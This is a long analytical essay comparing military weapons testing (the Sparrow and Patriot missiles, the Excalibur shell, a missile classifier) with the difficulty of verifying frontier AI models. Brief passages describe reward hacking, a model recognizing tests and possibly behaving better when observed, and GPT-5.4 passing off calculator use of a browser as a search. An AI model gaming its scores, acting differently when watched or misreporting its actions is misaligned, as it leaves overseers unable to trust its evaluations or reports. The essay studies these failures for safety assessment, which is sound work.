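# Lessons from Military Reliance on Brittle AI for Deploying Frontier AI That Cannot Be Verified

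## Brittle weapons, unverifiable models and the question they share

For decades, armed forces have used automated systems to find targets, to recommend when to fire and, in some air defenses, to fire. These systems react faster than people and track more objects at once. They also fail, sometimes in ways nobody anticipated. Officials therefore have to use test results that they know are incomplete to decide whether to give troops the system.

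Companies and governments now face much the same decision about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The models offer an advantage, rivals are building them too, and nobody can rule out in advance that a model will do something dangerous. Military experience is useful mainly because armed forces have been making such decisions long enough to have written rules, broken some of them and investigated the results. Most of the public record is American, so it mostly shows how one wealthy military under an inquisitive legislature has coped. Other militaries may have done better or worse.

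CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes a problem for commanders who rely on AI in a brief on military decision-making. They want AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy's intentions, but relying on it adds uncertainty about when the AI will fail and how badly. CSET recommends making failures rarer and containing those that happen, because no one can guarantee that a probabilistic system will behave exactly as intended. It does not conclude that commanders should avoid AI.

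A system is *unverifiable* when no available test or proof can rule out dangerous behavior in advance. This is a weaker claim than calling the system dangerous, because an unverifiable system may work without trouble for years, but nobody could have shown beforehand that it would.

### A target classifier that stopped working

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental program for recognizing missiles in sensor data. The program did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Its accuracy dropped to about 25 percent on data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down for several missiles. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report on Simpson's remarks by the news site Defense One, the program's confidence in those answers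 was 90 percent.

This is an example of *brittleness*, in which a system performs well in the conditions its makers built and tested it for but fails abruptly outside them. The example is only an anecdote. Simpson gave no count of images, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we cannot tell which change caused the failure. But it shows why brittleness is worse than ordinary inaccuracy. An operator who relied on the confidence score would have had no warning.

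Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The obvious remedy is to collect more data, as makers of driverless cars do, but a military often can't, since it may have plenty of overhead imagery but very few pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from any other angle. Collecting the right data also requires someone to notice which pictures are missing.

### Verification, validation and assurance

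Before trusting a system, engineers *verify* that it meets its specification and *validate* that the specification was right for the job. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025) makes the same distinction for models and data in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Verification compares a model with the developer's description of it, and validation compares the model with the real world for a particular intended use.

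Suppose the specification for Simpson's classifier had asked for 90 percent accuracy on slanted views of single missiles. The classifier could have passed verification but would have failed validation, because wartime images also include overhead views of several missiles.

The wider goal is *assurance*, which means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) breaks assurance into a claim about what must hold, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument connecting the two. People skip the argument. With the missile classifier, the claim was that it recognizes missiles, and the evidence was a good test score. The argument, which perhaps nobody spelled out, was that future images would resemble the test images. The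 score was accurate, but this argument turned out to be wrong.

Richard and colleagues also distinguish testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data, and separate both from the decision to field a weapon. Whoever makes that decision also weighs military need, cost and schedule. A weapon can therefore reach troops despite a poor evaluation, and sometimes fielding it is the right decision.

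### Why a learned system resists verification

Testers can start verifying ordinary software by comparing the rules programmers wrote with the specification. The Department of Defense guidebook treats older, rule-based AI as "just software" for this purpose, with the usual difficulties but no new ones.

In machine learning, developers take a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values (its parameters), feed it examples, and let a training procedure adjust the values until the outputs score well. The system's logic comes from patterns in the training data, not from hand-written code. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI, opens its guidance with this contrast. Training the same system twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a tester who has checked one cannot approve the other without testing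 it.

This leaves the verifier without a complete specification. Nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels count as a missile launcher, and if someone could, machine learning would be unnecessary. The examples and the scoring rule substitute for the specification but cover only part of it. The guidebook warns testers about "reward hacking", in which a model trained by trial and error exploits a flaw in the scoring. In a sense such a model meets its specification exactly, so it scores well in training, but it then performs badly in operation.

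No one can enumerate the inputs either. A small gray image, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256<sup>10,000</sup> forms, a number with about 24,000 digits. Test pilots cannot fly every combination of speed and altitude, but they can fly some and interpolate because an aircraft's behavior mostly changes smoothly between the tested points. Physics predicts where it doesn't, such as near the speed of sound, so pilots know in advance to be careful there. For most learned systems, no theory predicts where behavior will change abruptly. Tiny changes in input can flip the output, and patches of bad performance can occur anywhere in the range of conditions, not only at its edges. The guidebook concludes that standard statistical test designs tend to overestimate how predictable a learned system is. It recommends measuring worst-case performance separately from average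 performance, with testers actively looking for failures.

An enemy will also look for weaknesses in a system. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) mentions a test in which marines hidden in a cardboard box approached an autonomous weapon without its sensors detecting them. Plummer works for an advocacy group and argues for slower adoption, and the article gives no details of the trial. Still, it is hard to imagine a test plan that would have included this tactic. The researcher Arthur Holland Michel, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, makes the general point that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample on which developers build and verify a system.

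Looking inside a vision model offers limited help with these problems, because researchers understand only in part how such models work. A model can have hundreds of millions of parameters, and individual parameters generally have no plain meaning in terms of the task. Formal methods, which apply mathematical proof to software, can in some cases bound how large a trained model's errors can get. Such a bound is useful, but it requires a definition of what counts as an error, and nobody has one for "recognize a missile."

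### Why a general-purpose model is harder still

A target classifier does one task, while a frontier model may draft a letter, write a program and summarize an intelligence report within the same hour, though its developers did not train it separately for each. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that ChatGPT, OpenAI's language model, somewhat surprised its own developers with its ability to write programs from a general description. Testers have to find out how well such a model does a given task and also which other tasks it can be trusted with, and there is no limit to the tasks they could check. This causes the most difficulty for validation, which checks whether the specification suits the intended use, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

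The Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook describes the testing of generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) as still in its infancy. The manual on operational testing, issued two months earlier, excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until the procedures for testing them mature. Frontier models are generative, and their developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train them, so the manual as issued did not cover them.

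The difficulty grows again when developers turn a model into an *agent* by giving it memory, tools and a goal and letting it act over many steps. Richard and colleagues point out that established testing required possible behaviors to be bounded well enough for a sample to represent the whole, though it never required a list of every one. An agent chooses its own sources of information, each of its outputs becomes an input to the next step, and if it keeps memories, the system that passed a test changes with use. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them, and concluded that agents weaken every one. They think narrower claims can still be supported, such as claims about an agent confined to a bounded mission with limits enforced while it runs, provided that the methods for supporting them mature. Even the developers of frontier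 models cannot interpret the models' internal mechanisms, so evaluation consists mostly of observing what a model does with selected inputs. The discussion after the military evidence addresses whether these differences from older weapons invalidate the comparison or only complicate it.

### How an American weapon normally reaches the troops

In the United States, a weapon normally goes through developmental testing, operational testing, a legal review and a safety review before a fielding decision. The two reviews take place alongside the testing.

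Developmental testing checks whether the design works. Contractors and the government both conduct it before initial production or deployment, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The program manager, the official in charge of developing and buying the weapon, is responsible for getting it done. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering approves the test strategy for one class of major programs. For the other programs the Under Secretary oversees, he or she analyzes the data independently and advises.

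In *operational testing*, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) calls for trained operators, a version of the system representative of the one troops will receive, extreme weather and terrain, and realistic threats. Test organizations within the Army, Navy and Air Force run the trials, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads a separate Pentagon office, oversees them.

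The Director's powers come from Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Operational testing of a major weapon program may not begin until the Director has approved the plan in writing. The manufacturer's employees may not take part, except in roles they would fill in combat, and an assessment based only on computer simulation does not count. For AI systems, the 2024 manual adds an independent set of test data that developers never see. After testing, the Director reports on whether it was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress receives the report in the same form as the Secretary of Defense, and the Pentagon may not make a final decision to go beyond low-rate production until Congress has it. A parallel section of the U.S. Code requires realistic tests of how well systems survive attack and how lethal munitions are.

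The law requires the Director's report before full production can begin, but the report does not have to be favorable, so the Director has no veto. The law also leaves room for the Pentagon to field a weapon before the production decision and the report, in which case the Director must report as soon as practicable.

In the legal review, lawyers from the military service acquiring the weapon judge whether it complies with the law of war. They consider whether a treaty bans it, whether it is of a kind that causes needless suffering, and whether troops can direct it at military targets at all. The safety review covers hazards to the weapon's users and to bystanders. The program manager must obtain the necessary certifications, and if the weapon uses AI, the test strategy must cover safety in the functions that depend on the AI. The greater the remaining risk, the more senior the official who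 must accept it. Autonomous weapons go through a further review by senior officials under a separate Pentagon directive.

An acquisition official, not a tester, decides whether to field a system. This official has traditionally been called the milestone decision authority, and for some of the largest programs an under secretary has held the role. In November 2025 the Pentagon reorganized this chain of command, which now runs from the program manager to a "portfolio acquisition executive". *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) describes this executive as the single accountable official. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives these executives power to move money and adjust a system's features to deliver on time and under budget. Clear responsibility is a gain, but it also means that the official whose job is to deliver a system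 decides what to do about its unresolved failures.

That makes an independent operational test office more important, but the Pentagon's has shrunk. Congress created the office in 1983 because, CBS News recounts, it worried that the Pentagon lacked a clear, independent view of how weapons performed. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilian positions. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites redundant and non-essential functions that hindered rapid deployment. Figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorized civilian positions before the order, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which also cites GAO, gives a starting figure of 126. The number of programs the office oversees fell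 from 265 to 173 within a year, for several reasons.

Staff told GAO that they now covered more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented operational shortcomings. Seeing colleagues lose their jobs may have made them pessimistic, but they also knew the workload firsthand. In August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had removed all its public reports from its website.

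The complaint behind the cuts has some basis. GAO found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and program officials often blame problems discovered in testing. But GAO believes testing mostly exposes problems that already existed, because programs start from optimistic assumptions that prove wrong in testing. If so, cutting the testers would save less time than it appears to and would leave the defects in the weapons.

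Even at full strength, the office could only make sure that decision-makers had heard about a weapon's problems from someone outside the program. It could not prove the weapon safe. Without such proof, militaries have relied on statistical evidence from trials, limits on where and when a system may act, the layered safeguards around nuclear weapons, human operators who can intervene, and corrections after failures in the field.

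## How much testing can prove about rare failures

Suppose a new missile works in all 20 of its test shots. It may never fail, or it may fail fairly often and have been lucky in the tests. A short calculation shows how high its failure rate could be before 20 straight successes become hard to believe.

Let *p* be the probability that a single shot fails. If the shots are independent, the probability that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, testers reject any value of *p* that would give a perfect run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value they cannot reject solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives

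*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 20 shots this comes to about 14 percent. A missile that fails one time in seven would still get through 20 shots without a failure almost one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, and engineers who know the design may have good reason to think so, but the 20 shots alone don't show it.

When *n* is large, the formula simplifies to about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one trial fails, the 3 becomes 4.7, so supporting the 1-in-1,000 claim takes about 4,700 trials. Testers could fire that many rifle rounds, but few programs could afford to fire that many guided missiles.

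### What the calculation assumes

The trials have to be independent. Twenty shots at the same drone on the same clear morning may be worth little more than one, because whatever helped the first succeed also helped the rest. In war, an enemy who finds a trick that works will repeat it, so failures cluster. A software update can have a similar effect by putting the same fault into every copy on the same day.

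The test conditions also have to be a fair sample of the conditions of use. An enemy looks for conditions that the system handles badly, as the marines in the cardboard box did, but weapons have also done worse in combat than in tests for more ordinary reasons. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, pointed out that engineers had no way to convert a program's measured reliability in one environment into a figure for another. An update can make earlier tests unrepresentative even if it leaves the old functions alone, because a new feature may lead people to use the system for something else.

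Finally, the system in use has to be the one the testers tested. Enemy tampering breaks this assumption, and so does a well-meant repair. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and the only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired software for a long time without trouble. Strictly speaking, each change resets the count of perfect trials to zero.

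This is a practical problem for frontier models because developers replace them every few months. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often successive versions of GPT-5 produced hateful content that OpenAI prohibits. In real ChatGPT use, the rate was about 11 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5, 38 for GPT-5.1, 18 for GPT-5.2 and 39 for GPT-5.4. Even an accurate measurement of GPT-5 would have underestimated the rate for GPT-5.1 by a factor of about three. The rates of many kinds of misbehavior also drifted while a single version was in use, perhaps because OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions.

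### Why nobody can test software to one failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of all the airplanes of one type. Engineers translate this into about one failure per billion flight hours. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to demonstrate similar reliability by testing. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

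In practice, engineers fix each bug as it appears, and they can use the trend to predict how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which programmers had removed bugs from a program until it failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

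Longer testing brings diminishing gains in reliability because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, and each remaining bug rarely causes one. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

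Having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote improves reliability. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre programs could make one excellent system. In experiments the gain was much smaller, partly because some inputs are harder than others and separate teams get the same ones wrong. Measuring how often the versions fail together would require the same impossible amount of testing.

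Littlewood and Strigini also give a rule for an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50 percent chance of running for another 1,000. An observer who wants to be 95 percent sure can count on only about 53 more hours.

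An exception is a system that can be tested much faster than it is used. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day in service and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. They set this case aside because aircraft controls handle ten or more inputs a second. Language models are closer to the exception because a developer can run many copies at once and doesn't have to wait for users to type. A developer could easily run three million trials. Choosing prompts that resemble future use is harder, and so is judging the answers, which Butler and Finelli warned can take longer than producing them.

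### What earlier evidence can add

Airliners fly safely with software that nobody tested for a billion hours, so testing can't be the only source of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that the rest comes from engineers studying what could go wrong, keeping the critical parts simple and separate, and checking the program against its specification. If this work justifies 95 percent confidence that the software contains no dangerous faults, testing only has to address the remaining 5 percent chance that it contains some.

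*Conservative Bayesian inference* combines the two. An assessor states a belief that the earlier evidence supports, makes the least favorable assumption about everything else, and updates the result as test hours accumulate. Bloomfield and Rushby say that *n* hours without failure can then justify expecting about 10*n* more, instead of *n*. They also don't ask for the whole billion hours at once. A new airliner type flies relatively little in its first year, so confidence in 100,000 hours without failure might be enough, and 10,000 failure-free hours of testing would provide it. The first year's record then supports the second year, when more aircraft are flying.

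The argument depends on whether the prior belief is justified. Someone who is 95 percent sure that a program has no dangerous faults is already at least 95 percent sure, before running any tests, that it will never fail dangerously. Littlewood and Strigini were skeptical of claims that rest on a good development method. If a method has succeeded in all of its *n* previous uses and nothing else is known, they put the chance that it succeeds next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 percent, assuming the new project resembles the old ones.

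The prior is even weaker for learned systems. Bloomfield and Rushby think these systems may not qualify for the tenfold gain, because nobody understands how they work well enough to say why they should be free of dangerous faults. Developers can more easily adopt gradual release, giving a model to a few users first and adding more as its track record grows, as long as early failures are survivable and the model stays unchanged long enough to build that record.

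The other option is to rely less on the software. British guidelines for nuclear plants, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that required greater reliability then needed separate protection to achieve it.

### One in a million, a billion times

Suppose a developer runs 3 million realistic trials of a frontier model without a dangerous failure. This would support the claim that the model fails less than once in a million uses. But a model that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people now send language models billions of queries a day. To support the claim that the model averages less than one dangerous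 failure per billion uses, the developer would need about 3 billion trials without one.

The same failure rate would be excellent for a missile. An armed force that fired 5,000 of them would have only a 0.5 percent chance of seeing even one failure. A standard of evidence that is adequate for a missile can therefore be far too weak for a model, because people use the model so much more. A thousand failures would be a nuisance if they were rude replies, but a disaster if they were usable recipes for a chemical weapon.

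### Estimating failures too rare to see

Counting only passes and failures throws information away. A tester who records how far each shot landed from the center of the target learns more from 20 hits than one who only counts them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, looked for a similar measure for language models. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small probability of answering it, and that probability varies with the wording. They measured this probability for each test query, even when the model's actual reply was harmless.

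Most of the danger comes from the few worst queries, and a larger set of queries will usually contain worse ones. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues turned each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall in a nearly straight line as the score rises. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to a larger number of queries.

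They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the combinations of sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, not just the highest, underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

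This is progress, because a developer could learn from a few hundred harmless replies that a harmful one is likely at a larger scale. But the forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue to billions of queries, though checking this would have cost too much. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many ways. The test queries came from the same source as the queries they represented, and no attacker adapted to the model's answers. The method reduces the number of trials needed, but test conditions must still match the conditions of use.

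Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a single query gets a harmful reply by deliberately making such replies common. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, collect harmful replies from it, and then correct for the alteration. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, they count it as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

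They demonstrated this on small open models, and the method requires access to a model's inner workings, so an outside tester often couldn't use it. Their results also show why one measurement per query is too few. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when they took one reply to each, but to 74 percent at least once when they took 10,000 replies to each. Innocent rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), a study of prompts that make models consume excessive resources, also reports that its estimates varied substantially with the model and the prompts chosen, in tests that included two frontier models.

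An unsafe version is most useful if it fails in the same ways as the original. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well existing methods achieve this, using a billion labeled replies from a very small model as the reference. Although the behaviors were simple enough for a text search to detect, such as swearing, no method was accurate without heavy computation. Giving the model special instructions took little computation, but the failures it produced were not typical of the original's. Training the model on genuine examples worked better, but finding those examples required sampling the original model a great many times, which the methods were supposed to avoid.

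In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues predicted how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and used another model to grade it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, they graded real conversations the same way to check their predictions. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on how often it used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35, about 21 times the prediction. A larger sample would not have helped much, because the main cause was a mismatch between the simulation and the real service.

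For GPT-5.4, the simulation was also no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better than that assumption where rates changed a lot, which is where a developer most needs a warning. OpenAI puts the lowest rate the method can detect at about 1 in 200,000 messages, roughly what the 3/*n* rule gives for the 700,000 replies that Williams and colleagues searched for new problems. For a kind of misbehavior that nobody had listed in advance, the limit was about 1 in 35,000, because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

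Using real conversations did help with a problem that missile testers don't have, which is that a model may recognize when it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of the examples from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of real conversations and about 5 percent of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, running more tests it can recognize will only measure its test behavior more precisely.

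## Why weapons do worse in combat than on the test range

Weapons usually perform better in tests than in war because the test conditions are easier. On a test range, the target flies a known course, experienced crews fire carefully maintained equipment, and no enemy has had time to study the weapon. After a war, the people who count the successes may have budgets or reputations that depend on the count. Armies and their auditors have estimated all of these effects, some much more reliably than others.

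### A missile built to hit bombers

In Vietnam, American fighters carried a radar-guided missile called the AIM-7 Sparrow. By 1968 it had disappointed the Navy for three years, and Captain Frank Ault led a team to find out why. The team's report, Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), compares the Sparrow's performance in production tests of new missiles, firings by the fleet in the United States, and combat. A shot succeeds only if every link in a chain works, so the team estimated the probability that each link would work and multiplied the probabilities.

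| What has to work | Production tests | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's missile control system, and the missile itself | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Rocket motor | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Aircrew | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuze | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Whole shot | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The success rate fell from 57 percent to 23 percent before any enemy appeared. Equipment problems caused nearly all of that drop. Sailors had to store, test and repair the missiles, and aircraft carried them on repeated flights. One new control system ran for only five to ten hours on average between failures. Its built-in test was supposed to show mechanics which part to replace, but it did so only 18 percent of the time in a study at one air station.

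In combat, the control system and missile did about as well as in the fleet firings. Most of the further drop in performance came from aircrew errors and from motors that failed to fire. The aircrew errors included firing from positions where the missile could not hit, and pilots had little help in avoiding them. The control system's computer was designed for a large bomber flying high and straight, but the targets were small fighters turning at low altitude. The F-4's displays made pilots look down when they needed to look outside. The missile also took about five seconds to get ready and launch, which is a long time in a dogfight. Squadrons had spent much of their time attacking ground targets, so they had practiced less for air combat.

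Ault's team concluded that production tests focused too much on the missile, neglected the aircraft that had to guide it, and did not adequately simulate combat. The 57 percent figure measured, perhaps accurately, how well new missiles worked when experts handled them.

The team called the bomber-hunting design a primary reason for the poor results in combat, but judged that unreliable equipment and poor maintenance did more harm than design flaws. The table partly supports both views, because equipment explains most of the loss between the factory and the fleet, and the unsuitable design explains part of the loss in combat. The team recommended freezing the designs and concentrating on reliability, even if that meant giving up better performance. In the three months between the team's first and last meetings, the Navy fired 12 more Sparrows in combat and shot down no aircraft with them.

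The Sparrow's hit rate did eventually improve, but it took more than 20 years. *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, gives 27 hits in 340 launches, or 8 percent, for the bombing campaign early in the war. (Ault's 13 percent comes from a different set of firings.) Ault's report led the Navy to found its TOPGUN school for fighter crews, according to the defense website War on the Rocks. But the Sparrow's hit rate in 1972 and 1973 was only 11 percent, and according to a U.S. Air Force history, wartime changes to missile designs made little difference. In the 1991 Gulf War, newer Sparrows hit 51 percent of the time, close to what the old ones had achieved in production tests. Some of the improvement may have come from facing a different enemy rather than from better engineering.

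### Faster missiles and a drifting clock

The Army designed the Patriot air defense system to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to stop short-range ballistic missiles. The Army said that engineering tests of the newest version against missile targets had been completely successful, according to *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a Congressional Research Service study. Then Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the Army had to defend against Iraqi Scuds modified to fly farther.

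The Iraqi missiles flew at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, while the Soviet missiles that Patriot was meant to stop flew at 5,200 to 5,900, according to *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), a director's testimony to Congress for GAO (then the General Accounting Office). The Army and its contractor changed the software to handle the faster missiles in less than a week. After the fighting began, they changed it twice more, to intercept Scuds at higher altitude and to reduce false targets. Patriot's perfect test record was weak evidence of how it would do against the Iraqi missiles.

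The worst failure came in February 1991, when a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track a Scud. The Scud killed 28 people and wounded about 100, according to *High Tech Weapons In Desert Storm*, by the watchdog group POGO. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software error that grew the longer the system stayed on.

Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, just as one third cannot be written exactly in decimal. The computer kept only 24 binary digits, so each tick lost about a ten-millionth of a second. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so its clock was about a third of a second off. A Scud travels more than 2,000 feet in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky.

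After one hour, the same error would have been about 24 feet. Testers could have run many short trials without seeing a miss, because none would have kept the system running long enough for the error to matter. Restarting the computer would have reset the error to zero. The Army received Israeli data showing a loss of accuracy two weeks before the attack, but the corrected software didn't reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

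### How many Scuds did Patriot stop?

On February 15, 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the factory that made Patriot that it had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it engaged. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, the Army claimed success in December 1991 against more than 80 percent of Scuds in Saudi Arabia and more than 50 percent in Israel, then cut these figures to about 70 and 40 percent by April 1992. That September, a second GAO report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), which has the same main title as Davis's testimony, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in only about 9 percent of engagements. Another 16 percent had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close.

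These figures measure different things. An intercepted Scud can still deliver its warhead. The Army counted an engagement as a success if Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead, or knocked the Scud off course without significant damage to the defended area. It counted a failure if a powerful explosion on the ground caused significant damage. Under these rules, a Scud that broke up or failed on its own could easily be mistaken for a Patriot success. GAO counted only the successes backed by good evidence, so its 9 percent is not an estimate of how often Patriot worked.

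Much of the Army's evidence was poor. Davis found that one of the two main sources was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls that its keeper had never meant as an analysis of performance. Some operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The other source was a draft report that covered about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia. It assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found damage on the ground, but some units had not looked for damage. A single engineer had inspected the sites over 24 days, often after people had filled the craters and removed the debris. One photograph of a supposedly disabled warhead showed a fuel tank.

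The Army's count also left out how many missiles each success took. Crews typically fired two Patriots at each target, but the deputy project manager considered the number fired irrelevant to effectiveness. Davis disagreed, and the number would matter to any commander with a limited supply. The Army had also ignored missiles fired at false targets. Patriot misidentified targets with more serious results in 2003, when it shot down allied aircraft.

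The harshest critic was Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) summarizes his conclusions that Patriot had destroyed no Scud warheads and had not reduced damage in the areas it protected. He based these conclusions heavily on 140 videos shot by television crews. In testimony to Congress, Postol (1992) described footage of a Patriot exploding while the warhead flew on and exploded on the ground about 11 seconds later. He thought the Patriot had probably homed in on a piece of the Scud's fuel tank, which was easier for radar to detect than the warhead.

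The Army did not trust ordinary video to capture such fast events. The objection is reasonable for near misses, which nobody can measure at 30 frames a second because a Scud moves more than 200 feet between frames. It is weaker against footage of an explosion on the ground, though a viewer could mistake a fuel tank for a warhead, as the Army's engineer did. Postol's collection covered only about 30 percent of engagements, and news crews had not chosen those engagements at random.

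The Army had much better evidence about Patriot's tests than about its performance in war. On its test range at White Sands, the military films interceptions with many high-speed cameras. In the Gulf it had none, and Patriot crews had to press a button during an attack to print a record of it. Hildreth, who looked only at the Army's 1991 data, told Congress that the data would support a claim of just one warhead kill, Time reported. The real number may well be higher, but nobody can establish it now because the Army did not collect the necessary data.

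### A guided shell that stopped hitting

The Excalibur is an artillery shell that steers itself. The Kyiv Post explains that the crew enters the target's coordinates before firing, and the shell then tracks its position with motion sensors and corrects them using GPS signals. A jammer can drown out the GPS signals or send false ones, making the shell drift off course.

Ukrainian researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. In January 2023, 55 percent of the shells were confirmed hits. That share fell to 7 percent by July and 6 percent by August, according to *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, Online.UA's summary of New York Times reporting. The cost of each hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. Two artillery commanders said the Ukrainian military had stopped using the shells, according to The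 Japan Times (2024).

The researchers blamed Russian jamming, but the figures are less precise than they look. According to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal, the early figure came from people watching where the shells landed. Crews later fired far fewer shells, and many of those landed unobserved. If the researchers counted these as misses, they exaggerated the fall in accuracy. The Kyiv Post adds that nobody has explained how close a shell had to land to count as a hit, and that wrong coordinates or hurried programming could also have caused misses. Some guided shells that did not use GPS also became less accurate, for unknown reasons. Jamming is still the most likely main cause, partly because other GPS-guided weapons got worse too.

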